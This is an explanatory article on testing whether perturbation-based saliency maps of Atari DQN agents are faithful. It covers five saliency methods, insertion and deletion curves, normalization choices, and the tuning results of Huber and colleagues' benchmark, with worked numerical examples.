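# Testing whether saliency maps of Atari agents are faithful: insertion and deletion curves, parameter randomization and stability

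## What is a saliency map of an Atari agent, and how do perturbation methods compute one?

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of a neural network's input by how much it mattered to the network's output. Laid over the input as a heat map, it is the usual way to explain the decisions of an image-processing network. Computer-vision researchers developed saliency maps for classifiers, which label photographs, and others then applied them to agents that learn to play video games, especially those of the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. These games are convenient because they take little computing power, differ a good deal from one another, and let anyone look at a frame of Breakout or Pong and form an opinion about what the agent should be looking at. However, that opinion is poor evidence of which pixels affected the agent's output.

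### The agent

The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In an Atari game, the reward is the change in the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained it on seven games with only the screen as input, using the same architecture and training settings for each.

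An Atari frame is a color image of 210 × 160 pixels. Mnih and colleagues converted each frame to grayscale, shrank it to 110 × 84 and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They stacked the last four processed frames because a single frame leaves out information a player needs, such as which way the ball is moving. The network's input is therefore 84 × 84 × 4, or 28,224 numbers. Convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, process this stack, and fully connected layers turn the result into one number for each action the game allows. The games in that study allowed between 4 and 18 actions.

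Each of those output numbers is a Q-value, the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes that action in the present state and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in every state. A trained DQN's policy is to compute all the Q-values in one pass through the network and take the action with the highest.

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) ran the central comparison of saliency methods on Atari agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained four DQNs, one per game, choosing games so that the agents would be very good at two (Breakout and Space Invaders) and bad at the other two (Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite). They used the DQN because many later agents build on it.

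A Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is. When the agent is about to lose its last life, every Q-value is low. When the board is nearly clear and no enemy is close, every Q-value may be high, and the choice between left and right may hardly matter. The advantage is the standard measure that separates the two. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) defines it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s), the value of the state, is the expected Q-value under the agent's policy.

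For a DQN this definition has an awkward consequence. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has a state value equal to that highest Q-value, so the advantage of the chosen action is zero in every state, and a measure that is always zero can't register anything. Wang and colleagues were designing a network with separate internal streams for value and advantage, and they ended up subtracting the mean over all actions instead of the maximum, because training was more stable that way. They noted that the two streams then lose their original meaning, being off by a constant, though the ranking of the actions stays the same. Huber and colleagues adopted the mean-based version for testing saliency maps:

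A(I, a) = q(I, a) − (mean of q(I, ·) over all actions)

Here I is the stack of frames and q(I, a) is the Q-value of action a. In the tests of Atari saliency maps, an action's "advantage" means its Q-value minus the mean Q-value over all actions. This only roughly isolates the choice of action. For example, if the Q-values are 10, 9 and 8 and the lowest drops to 5, the mean falls from 9 to 8 and the best action's advantage doubles from 1 to 2, although its lead over the second-best action is still 1.

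The same network can produce different saliency maps for its value estimate and its choice of action. Wang and colleagues drew maps for the value and advantage streams of their network on Enduro, a racing game. The value map highlighted the road, particularly the horizon where new cars appear, and the score display. The advantage map was nearly blank when the road ahead was clear, but lit up when a car was directly in front. "The" saliency map of an Atari agent is therefore ambiguous, whichever method is used, unless we specify which output it explains.

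### Why a convincing map may not be faithful

Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is the degree to which a map reflects what the agent's network uses. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that an explanation can be completely faithful only if it fully describes the model. They ask instead for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation matches how the model behaves near the input it explains. A feature can matter a lot near that input but very little overall, or the reverse.

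A saliency map can look plausible without showing what the agent relies on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the output of several well-known methods with that of an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network or its training data, and found them strikingly similar. It is probably even easier to be misled by a map of an Atari screen than by one of a photograph. A frame of Breakout contains little besides a ball, a paddle and some bricks on a black background, so any procedure that picks out shapes will mark things a human player cares about.

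A faithful map can also look wrong, because a network can rely on cues that no person would use. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a classifier that detects cows by the grass around them. A map that correctly highlights the grass would score poorly on a test that compares it with a box a person drew around the cow. They conclude that human judgment can measure how well a map matches what people would have pointed at, but not whether it shows the true cause of a decision.

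Researchers may also infer an agent's strategy from its saliency map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) describe a strong Pong agent whose map showed almost nothing except its own paddle as the ball came toward it. They inferred that the agent had learned to exploit a fully predictable opponent and had no need to track the ball. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on the map being faithful to the agent.

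*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) tested a similar interpretation. Strong Breakout agents dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks and send the ball up behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the highlighting should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks from left to right, and in another version mirrored the ball and paddle too. In neither case did the highlighting follow the tunnel to its new position. They also found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. The papers gave more direct experimental evidence for 3 of those claims.

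Huber and colleagues object that when a hypothesis like the one about Breakout fails, it is unclear whether the map misrepresented the network or a person misinterpreted the map. For example, an agent that has only dug tunnels on one side may respond to bricks on that side and not to tunnels in general, in which case the map would be faithful even though the interpretation was wrong.

User studies can also show that saliency maps are useful without showing that they are faithful. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each, some with maps of a chess program's chosen move and some without. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with maps from the paper's new method and 57% of those with no map. This is good evidence that the maps help chess players, but a map could help by highlighting the pieces a strong human would consider, regardless of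 what the program had computed. Huber and colleagues argue that a study with human judges may measure only how convincing the maps look, so they used tests that a computer can run without a judge.

### Five ways to perturb a frame

Methods for computing a saliency map fall into three families. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel's value changed slightly. Relevance-propagation methods start from the output and divide it among the neurons that contributed to it, working backward layer by layer to the pixels. Perturbation methods alter parts of the input, run the network again, and measure how the output changes.

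Perturbation methods need only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work on any agent, including one whose weights the investigator cannot see. Greydanus and colleagues also preferred them because the gradient may point toward a change in the pixels that corresponds to nothing in the game, whereas a viewer can picture what it means for part of the screen to blur. Perturbation methods can be slow, because each altered frame requires a pass through the network and a single map may require thousands of passes.

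All five methods that Huber and colleagues tested follow this recipe. They differ in the shape of the altered region, what replaces the hidden pixels (the fill), and how they turn a change in the output into a score. In the formulas below, q(I) is the Q-value of the action under study (normally the one the agent chose), I′ is the altered input, and S(λ) is the score of pixel λ. A "pixel" here is a screen position with four gray values, one from each frame in the stack, so a map has 84 × 84 scores.

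**Occlusion Sensitivity** is the oldest and simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a gray square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's probability for the correct label at each position. They wanted to know whether the network was recognizing the object or just the surroundings. Covering the face of a Pomeranian made the probability of "pomeranian" collapse, and if the ball in the picture was still visible the network switched to "tennis ball". Because Zeiler and Fergus gave few details of the algorithm, Huber and colleagues followed a public software package, tf-explain, and scored each pixel in the covered patch as

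S(λ) = 1 − q(I′)

The 1 makes sense when the output is a probability. It looks odd for Q-values, which can be 50, but the score is still in effect the drop in the Q-value, q(I) − q(I′). The expression equals that drop minus q(I) − 1, which is the same for every pixel in the frame and disappears once the map is normalized to a fixed range. The main experiments used black patches of 2 × 2 pixels.

If covering an enemy makes the agent's prospects look better, q(I′) is higher than q(I), so the drop is negative and the enemy scores below empty background. A reader who assumes that only the bright areas of an Occlusion map mattered will miss the enemy, even though its presence lowered q a lot.

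**Noise Sensitivity**, the method of Greydanus and colleagues, blurs instead of covering. The name is a little misleading, as the method adds no random noise. Their objection to the gray square was that it puts new edges and a new color into the picture, and these might themselves push the output somewhere: a gray square could raise a classifier's confidence that it is looking at an elephant. A blur spreads the existing pixels out. Over the ball in Pong, it makes the ball's position less certain without painting anything new. The altered frame is a blend,

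I′ = I · (1 − M) + blurred(I) · M

where the mask M is close to 1 at the center of the region and fades smoothly to 0 away from it. The score is

S(λ) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

that is, half the sum of the squared changes over all the agent's action outputs. Squaring removes the sign, so the enemy of the previous paragraph would score high. Summing brings in the actions the agent did not take, which becomes important when the network's weights are randomized. To save time, Greydanus and colleagues computed the score only at every fifth pixel in each direction and interpolated the rest. Huber and colleagues blurred circles of radius r at every r-th pixel, with a radius of 3 in the final runs.

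Greydanus and colleagues originally applied the method to actor-critic agents, which have separate outputs for the policy and the value of the state, and drew a separate map for each, blue for the policy and red for the value. These agents also had a recurrent memory and received one frame at a time, so the blur affected only the present frame. A DQN has no separate policy output, so Huber and colleagues replaced π(I) with the vector of Q-values. This is the natural substitute, but every Q-value includes the value of the state, so a score designed to track the policy now tracks both policy and value.

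**RISE** hides many places at once. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average output over random masks, counting only the masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[ q(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

The symbol ⊙ means that the mask multiplies the image pixel by pixel, so a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black and a value of 1 leaves it alone. If the output tends to be high when λ is visible, λ gets a high score. No one can average over every possible mask (for an 84 × 84 frame there are 2 to the power 7,056 of them), so the method draws N masks and computes

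S(λ) = (1 / pN) · Σ q(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

where p is the probability that a mask cell is open. Petsiuk and colleagues do not draw each pixel of the mask independently, since a slight change in scattered pixels can swing a network's output wildly. They fill a small grid with zeros and ones, enlarge it to the size of the image with smooth transitions, and shift it by a random amount. Huber and colleagues used 1,000 masks made from 8 × 8 grids with p at one half, which means that on average half of the screen goes dark in every altered frame. Occlusion Sensitivity measures a patch with everything else in place. RISE measures it amid random gaps, and so gives some credit to a pixel that matters only when something else is missing.

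**LIME**, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, first cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighboring pixels with similar color. It then makes a set of altered images in which a random selection of superpixels is "off" and records the network's output for each. To these data it fits a simple substitute model, usually a linear one:

g(z′) = w · z′

The vector z′ has a 1 for each superpixel that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The fit minimizes the squared error Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where f(z) is the network's output for the altered image z, and the weight π(z) is larger when z is closer to the original image. Another term in the objective keeps the substitute simple, for example by limiting how many superpixels may have a nonzero weight. Each superpixel's score is its fitted weight in w, and every pixel inside it gets that score.

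LIME is therefore limited by its segmentation and its linear model. If the segmentation joins the ball to a piece of background, LIME cannot score the ball separately, however many samples it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the input being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They also mention behavior that superpixels cannot express, such as a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its overall sepia tint. Huber and colleagues filled the deleted superpixels with black and ran LIME with three segmentation algorithms, Felzenszwalb, SLIC and Quickshift. They requested 200 segments from SLIC, or about 35 pixels per segment.

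**SARFA** (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), the method that Puri and colleagues tried on the chess players, leaves the choice of perturbation open and changes how its effect is scored. They illustrate the need for it with a position in which the chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps two enemy pieces. White's queen and one of the black pawns have no part in this tactic, so Puri and colleagues want neither on the map. But removing the queen lowers the Q-value of every move, so a method that scores only the drop in the Q-value marks the queen as important. Removing the pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, so a method that adds up changes over all actions marks the pawn.

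To discount the queen, SARFA converts the Q-values into shares with a softmax, which raises e to the power of each Q-value and divides by the total. The shares add up to 1 and do not change if all Q-values move by the same amount. With P(I, a′) as the share of the chosen action a′, the first ingredient is the loss of share:

Δp = P(I, a′) − P(I′, a′)

To discount the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action, computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, and measures how much those shares have shifted. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and grows as they come apart. A simple transformation turns it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

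K = 1 / (1 + KL)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients, which is low whenever either of them is low:

S(λ) = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean is meaningful only for positive numbers, so the formula is meant for perturbations that reduce the chosen action's share. Huber and colleagues combined this score with black circles of radius 2 in most of their tests, and with the blur from Noise Sensitivity in an additional run.

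Published descriptions of SARFA differ in two ways that could cause errors when reimplementing it. The 2021 preprint of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, defines K as the KL divergence itself. This would reward a perturbation for disturbing the other actions, which is the opposite of the term's purpose. The journal version uses K = 1/(1 + KL), as Puri and colleagues do. Both versions report the same benchmark scores for SARFA, so the error was probably in the write-up and not in the code. A smaller discrepancy is the order of the distributions, which affects the KL divergence. Puri and colleagues put the perturbed state first, while the journal version puts the original first.

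### Two perturbations of the same frame

These scores can differ widely. Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 10, 9 and 8, so it takes the first. Perturbation A hides one patch of the screen and lowers all three Q-values by 2. Perturbation B hides another patch and lowers only the chosen action's Q-value, by 1.5.

| | Original | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values | 10, 9, 8 | 8, 7, 6 | 8.5, 9, 8 |
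| Action with the highest Q-value | first | first | second |
| Advantage of the first action | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noise Sensitivity score | | 6 | 1.125 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity score | | 2 | 1.5 |
| SARFA score | | 0 | about 0.53 |

For Noise Sensitivity, A gives ½ × (2² + 2² + 2²) = 6 and B gives ½ × 1.5² = 1.125. Occlusion Sensitivity reports the plain drop. For SARFA, the softmax share of the first action is 0.665 in the original frame. Under A it stays at 0.665, because all the Q-values moved together, so Δp and the score are both 0. Under B it falls to 0.307. The other two actions have not changed relative to each other, so KL is 0 and K is 1, and the score is 2 × 0.358 / 1.358, or about 0.53. (With the preprint's K, which would be 0 here, B would score nothing at all.)

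RISE and LIME need many masks, but we can include them in the comparison if we assume that the effects of the two patches add up when both are hidden. LIME's linear model then fits exactly, with a weight of 2 for A's patch and 1.5 for B's. If RISE leaves each patch visible half the time, the average Q-value is 9.25 when A's patch is visible, 9 when B's is, and 8.25 when a pixel that has no effect is visible. Both methods rank A's patch above B's, as Occlusion and Noise Sensitivity do, while SARFA ranks B's patch higher.

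Perturbation A lowers the agent's estimate of the state's value but leaves its advantage and its choice of action unchanged. Perturbation B reduces the advantage to 0 and makes the agent switch to the second action. It also lowers the value slightly, as the best available Q-value drops from 10 to 9. A map meant to explain why the agent rates its position so highly should highlight A's patch, while a map meant to explain why it moved left rather than right should highlight B's. Four of the five methods give A's patch the larger score, even though perturbing it did not change the move.

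Despite its reversal, SARFA may still be wrong about some choices. A third perturbation, C, raises the second action's Q-value from 9 to 10.5 and leaves the others unchanged, so the agent switches actions, as it did under B. Occlusion Sensitivity gives C a score of 0, since the chosen action's Q-value is unchanged, and Noise Sensitivity gives it 1.125, the same as B. SARFA gives it about 0.45. By the reasoning of Puri and colleagues, C is like the black pawn and should score close to 0, yet the K term barely lowers the score, which would be 0.47 with K fixed at 1. Their reasoning is also open to dispute, because if hiding a patch is enough to make the agent prefer another move, the patch looks like part of the reason for the move it made.

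SARFA's score also depends on the scale of the Q-values, because it uses a softmax. If the Q-values are 10, 9 and 8 and a perturbation lowers the chosen action's value to 9.5, the score is 0.21. If every number is ten times larger, so that the Q-values are 100, 90 and 80 and the drop is 5, the score is 0.01, although the agent's preferences differ only in scale. This matters in practice for Atari agents. Huber and colleagues found that their Pac-Man agent's Q-values were around 1 in some states and around 50 in others.

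The same agent provided a real example like perturbation A. The score display at the edge of the Pac-Man screen is a good indicator of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to decide where to turn next. Huber and colleagues report that the other methods often highlighted the display, while none of the SARFA maps they examined for that game did.

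## How do insertion and deletion curves score a saliency map?

We can check whether the score display in Pac-Man matters to the agent by hiding it, or by hiding almost everything else, and seeing how the Q-values change. Insertion and deletion curves apply this check to a saliency map's whole ranking of pixels. If the map is faithful, the pixels it ranks highest should have the largest effect on the agent's output.

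### The procedure

An insertion test of one map on one frame has five steps:

1. Rank all the pixels by saliency score, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the whole frame with the fill.
3. Restore the pixels in small batches, highest-ranked first, and run the network after each batch.
4. Plot the output under study against the fraction of pixels restored.
5. Take the area under the curve.

A deletion test starts from the real frame and replaces the highest-ranked pixels first. If the map is good, the insertion curve should rise early, giving a large area under the curve, and the deletion curve should fall early, giving a small one.

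Suppose we restore a frame in four batches, and the output is 0 for the fully masked frame and 1 for the real one. Map A produces the outputs 0, 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, while map B produces 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Each batch takes up a quarter of the horizontal axis, so the area under each piece of the curve is a quarter of the average of its two end points:

Map A: ¼ × (0.4 + 0.85 + 0.95 + 1) = 0.80

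Map B: ¼ × (0.05 + 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.8) = 0.375

With a given fill, a saliency map can only change the insertion and deletion curves between their endpoints. The endpoints are the same for every map because the order of the pixels makes no difference when all or none of them are visible.

The test uses only the ranking of the pixels, not the size of their scores. A map that gives the ball 0.9 and the paddle 0.8 gets the same area as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, if the order of all pixels stays the same. The test therefore can't detect when a map exaggerates the importance of the ball without changing the order. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so Huber and colleagues broke these ties by restoring the superpixels in order of score and the pixels inside each one in random order.

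An area of 0.80 is also hard to interpret on its own, because some networks respond strongly to a few pixels from almost anywhere in the image. Researchers usually compare it with a random baseline, which is the area for a map whose scores are drawn at random.

### From pixel-flipping to RISE

The idea goes back to a test on handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). Pixel values ran from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and the researchers "flipped" a pixel by multiplying its value by −1. The network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the pixels with the highest relevance scores first, but only slowly when they flipped those with scores closest to zero. Some of the high-scoring pixels were in blank areas next to the digit, and flipping the highest-scoring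 pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8.

Flipping works for digits because nearly every pixel is close to black or white. Photographs have no such natural opposite, and as Bach and colleagues noted, a gray box may hide a flower but won't hide a gray road. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, generalized the test to photographs by replacing patches of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. They wanted to count a region as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowered the classifier's score, and not just if one particular fill did. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve:

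AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ], summed from k = 0 to L and averaged over all images

Here f is the classifier's score, x₀ is the real image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. The AOPC is the average drop in the score, and a larger drop means a better map. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 patches, or 15.7% of the image, because they did not care how a map ordered the irrelevant pixels. They also compared each method with a random order, which did better than gradient-based maps on one of their three photograph collections.

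Petsiuk and colleagues gave the tests their present names and form when they introduced RISE. They ran each curve over the whole image, used the classifier's probability as the output, and added insertion as a complement to deletion. They started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges, because pasting pixels onto a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may label an oval restored region as a balloon. They used a constant value for deletion, since a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

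### What an agent changes

Huber and colleagues adapted the insertion test to their four Atari agents. They restored 84 pixels per step, about 1.2% of the 84 × 84 frame, so a full curve takes 84 steps. They applied the test to 1,000 frames from each game.

They ran every test twice, once filling with black and once with uniform random noise, rather than using the blurred canvas. Black is close to the background color of most Atari games, so a black fill makes objects disappear. Noise had performed well in Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), an earlier study of such tests on image classifiers. That study also found the results sensitive to the fill.

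On a black canvas, restoring a background pixel that was already black changes nothing, so the curve moves only when parts of objects return. Restoring any background pixel on a noisy canvas removes some noise, so the order in which a map ranks empty space can also raise or lower the area under the curve.

A classifier's probability for "goldfish" is a natural measure of its confidence in that label. In reinforcement learning, a Q-value mixes the value of the state with the merit of the action, so Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value of the action under study, as an indicator of state value, and that action's mean-based advantage.

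The two measures can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Suppose an agent has three actions and gives each a Q-value of 4 when the frame is fully masked. Restoring the score display adds 5 to all three. Restoring an enemy adds 1 to the first action, leaves the second unchanged and subtracts 1 from the third, so the real frame has Q-values of 10, 9 and 8. One map ranks the display first and the other ranks the enemy first, and each curve has two steps.

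| | Display first | Enemy first |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the first action | 4, 9, 10 | 4, 5, 10 |
| Area for the Q-value | 8 | 6 |
| Advantage of the first action | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Area for the advantage | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The Q-value test prefers the display-first map, and the advantage test prefers the enemy-first map.

In the real frame, the chosen action's Q-value is also the value of the state. However, the test follows that action through every partly restored frame, and in some of those frames the agent may prefer another. The measured Q-value is then lower than that of the best action available. Similarly, a high advantage curve doesn't guarantee that the agent would have made the same move. If a partly restored frame has Q-values of 9, 10 and 2, the first action's advantage is 2, twice what it was in the real frame of the example, but the agent would take the second action.

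### Normalization

Because the Pac-Man agent's Q-values vary so much from frame to frame, a few frames with high values can dominate a plain average. Huber and colleagues tried two ways to put the curves on a common scale. With x as the output at some step, t as the output for the real frame and b as the output for the fully masked frame, the options were

x / t, which makes every curve end at 1, and

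(x − b) / (t − b), which makes every curve start at 0 and end at 1.

To choose between them, they made 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity by varying the patch size, the patch color and whether the Q-values first went through a softmax. They ran each version on 1,000 Pac-Man frames with both fills and computed the standard deviation of the resulting 2,000 areas. The ranges below run from the version with the smallest standard deviation to the one with the largest.

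| | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 5.16 to 10.17 | 0.84 to 1.42 |
| x / t | 1.14 to 2.06 | 1.99 to 3.78 |
| (x − b) / (t − b) | 10.33 to 48.56 | 9.45 to 165.20 |

They chose the option with the smallest spread for each output, so they divided the Q-values by t and left the advantages unchanged. The areas for the two outputs are therefore in different units and cannot be meaningfully compared.

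The rule of preferring a small spread came from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, where a low standard deviation is an early sign that a test is reliable. The rule is a weak guide for choosing a normalization, because normalization changes the units. If every real frame had a Q-value of 10, dividing by 10 would cut the standard deviation to a tenth without changing any comparison between maps. This rescaling probably explains some of the drop in spread from 5.16–10.17 to 1.14–2.06. Comparing the spread with the gap between good maps and random ones would be more informative. Huber and colleagues also based their choice of normalization on one game and one saliency method, then applied it to all four games and every method.

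Huber and colleagues think forcing the curves to run from 0 to 1 did so badly because their agents sometimes valued the fully masked frame more highly than the real one. In that case t − b is negative and the formula turns the curve upside down. Suppose the masked Pac-Man frame has a Q-value of 12. Restoring a piece of fruit adds 6 and restoring a dangerous ghost subtracts 8, so the real frame has a Q-value of 10. Again there are two maps and two steps.

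| | Fruit first | Ghost first |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value at each step | 12, 18, 10 | 12, 4, 10 |
| Area, no normalization | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Area, x / t | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| Area, (x − b) / (t − b) | −1.25 | 2.25 |

Forcing the curve to run from 0 to 1 changes the 18 to −3 and leaves the 4 unchanged, which reverses the ranking of the maps. Dividing by t keeps the ranking if t is positive.

This inversion would add to the spread, but it probably isn't the main reason for a standard deviation as large as 165. A near-tie between the Q-values of the masked and real frames has a larger effect. If the masked frame in the example had a Q-value of 10.1 instead of 12, the denominator would be −0.1, and an output of 18 would become −79. The same problem would explain why dividing by t made the advantage less stable. When the choice of action hardly matters, the advantage in the real frame is close to zero,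 so dividing by it magnifies every fluctuation along the curve.

### Areas above 1

For normalized Q-values, Huber and colleagues report many mean areas under the curve greater than 1, although every curve ends at 1. For example, the mean for Occlusion Sensitivity on Frostbite with black fill is 5.65.

One possible explanation is the scale of the horizontal axis. If the axis counted the 84 steps, a curve that stayed at 1 would have an area of 84. The article doesn't state the scale, but judging by its numbers, the axis probably runs from 0 to 1, as in the algorithm of Petsiuk and colleagues. On an axis that counted steps, the last step alone would normally add nearly 1 to the area, because the frame is almost complete by then. Yet with black fill, random maps have mean Q-value areas of only 0.51 to 0.56 in three of the four games.

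On an axis from 0 to 1, the area under the curve equals its average height. A mean area of 5.65 therefore implies that the Frostbite agent gave the partly restored frames, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the real ones. Frames with a low real Q-value may account for much of this. If the real frame has a Q-value of 1 and a partly restored one has a Q-value of 20, the curve reaches 20 at that point. Dividing by t stops frames with high Q-values from dominating the average but gives more weight to frames with low ones.

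The fruit-first curve shows that the agent can value a frame more highly when part of it is missing. The curve reaches 1.8 after normalization because the agent can see the fruit but not yet the ghost. Occlusion Sensitivity would produce this ordering because it ranks a threat below empty background. Noise Sensitivity ignores the sign of a change and would put the ghost first, because the ghost has the larger effect. The area under the curve is 0.75 for the ghost-first map and 1.45 for the fruit-first map.

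The insertion test on Q-values therefore favors maps that rank features that raise the Q-value above those that lower it. This is reasonable if the map is meant to show only what raises the Q-value. It is unfair to a map meant to show everything the agent responds to, because correctly ranking a threat near the top reduces the area under the curve. The area can also be negative, since some of the agents gave fully masked frames strongly negative Q-values. In all these cases, the score depends on how the agent reacts to screens it would never see in play.

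### Why the benchmark left out deletion

Huber and colleagues did not use a deletion test because they felt it was too similar to the way perturbation methods make their maps. The overlap is clearest for Occlusion Sensitivity, which scores each patch by how much removing it lowers the Q-value. A deletion curve begins by removing the highest-scoring patches, so the method has an advantage at the start of the curve.

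The overlap is smaller further along the curve, where many patches are missing at once, because Occlusion Sensitivity never measures such combinations. Insertion has the same problem because the half-dark frames that RISE uses resemble the middle of an insertion curve with black fill. Huber and colleagues also found that maps made with black patches did best when the insertion canvas was black.

Deletion starts from the real frame, which is an advantage when testing agents. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces another perturbation method for image classifiers, prefers deletion because its early steps test the network on images close to the one being explained, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. This advantage shrinks as deletion continues, since the curve ends at the fully masked image where insertion starts. Stopping early, as Samek and colleagues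 did, would preserve most of it.

Deletion can also favor a different map than insertion does, so running both tests is not always redundant. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that giving its method a finer grid made the maps sharper and improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. This may partly explain why RISE, which produces smooth maps, does so well at insertion. The two tests did agree when Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on two image classifiers, ranking the methods in the same order both times.

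The disagreement also has a logical basis. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that two related criteria, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's score survives when we keep only the features that an explanation selects, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when we remove them. An insertion curve measures something like sufficiency at every cutoff, and a deletion curve measures something like comprehensiveness.

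A frame with two ghosts and two empty regions illustrates the difference. Suppose the output is 1 when the input contains enough evidence of danger and 0 otherwise. The complete map ranks both ghosts at the top, while the partial map ranks one ghost first and the other last.

| | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Either ghost is enough: complete map | 0.875 | 0.375 |
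| Either ghost is enough: partial map | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Both ghosts are needed: complete map | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Both ghosts are needed: partial map | 0.125 | 0.125 |

When either ghost is enough, the insertion curve jumps to 1 as soon as one of them appears, so insertion does not reveal that the partial map missed the other. Deletion does, because the output stays at 1 until both are gone. When the agent needs both ghosts, removing either one drops the output to 0, so only insertion reveals the omission. Atari screens often contain several enemies or bricks that could support the same move, so a benchmark that uses insertion alone may give a perfect score to a map that highlights just one of them.

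## Which methods score best when pixels are inserted into single frames?

No method scores best in every test. In Huber and colleagues' benchmark, Occlusion Sensitivity often leads when the test measures the Q-value, and SARFA usually leads when it measures the advantage. Both results depend on the method and the test filling in hidden pixels the same way. When the fills differ, the two methods often score below a random map.

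Huber and colleagues ran four versions of the insertion test, one for each combination of the two fills and two outputs, on 1,000 frames per game. They compared seven methods, counting LIME once for each of its three segmentation algorithms, and used a random map as the baseline.

### How the settings were chosen

Every perturbation method has settings, such as the size and color of the patch, and changing one can change the map completely. Researchers often adjust the settings by eye until the maps look reasonable, which may produce maps that are convincing but wrong. Huber and colleagues instead chose settings by insertion score. They tried 4,918 combinations and, for each method, kept the highest-scoring one that took no more than about three seconds per map. By the ranges they list, more than 2,000 of these combinations were for RISE and most of the rest were for LIME, compared with 40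 for Occlusion Sensitivity, 20 for SARFA and 10 for Noise Sensitivity.

To choose a winner, they had to reduce the four versions of the test to one number. For each combination, they averaged the areas for black and random fill, which gave one average for the Q-value (x) and one for the advantage (y). They then standardized both averages and added them:

tuning score = (x − mean of x) / (SD of x) + (y − mean of y) / (SD of y)

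A combination with average results scores 0. The ten scores listed for Noise Sensitivity add up to exactly 0, so Huber and colleagues evidently standardized within each method. The tuning scores can therefore be used to compare settings of the same method, but not to compare methods.

| | Best tuning score (time per map) | Best within the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 6.76 (10.9 s) | 2.33 (2.8 s) |
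| Noise Sensitivity | 3.08 (5.8 s) | 0.94 (2.6 s) |
| SARFA | 7.03 (12.1 s) | 1.46 (3.0 s) |
| RISE | 3.21 (5.1 s) | 2.66 (1.5 s) |
| LIME, Felzenszwalb | 4.35 (10.7 s) | 2.55 (1.7 s) |
| LIME, Quickshift | 6.24 (11.4 s) | 4.23 (2.8 s) |
| LIME, SLIC | 3.99 (3.1 s) | 3.86 (2.1 s) |

The time limit hurt some methods much more than others. Occlusion Sensitivity did best with patches of a single pixel, and SARFA with circles of radius 1, but such small regions require thousands of passes through the network. Doubling the width of the patch cuts the time to about a quarter. The time for RISE depends mainly on the number of masks, and reducing them from 3,000 to 1,000 hardly lowered its score. The time for LIME depends mostly on the segmentation method. Its slowest settings took 3.9 seconds with SLIC, 12.5 with Quickshift and 33.6 with Felzenszwalb. All times are for one Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan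 X graphics card. With a faster card or a longer time limit, Occlusion Sensitivity and SARFA would probably have scored higher in the final comparison.

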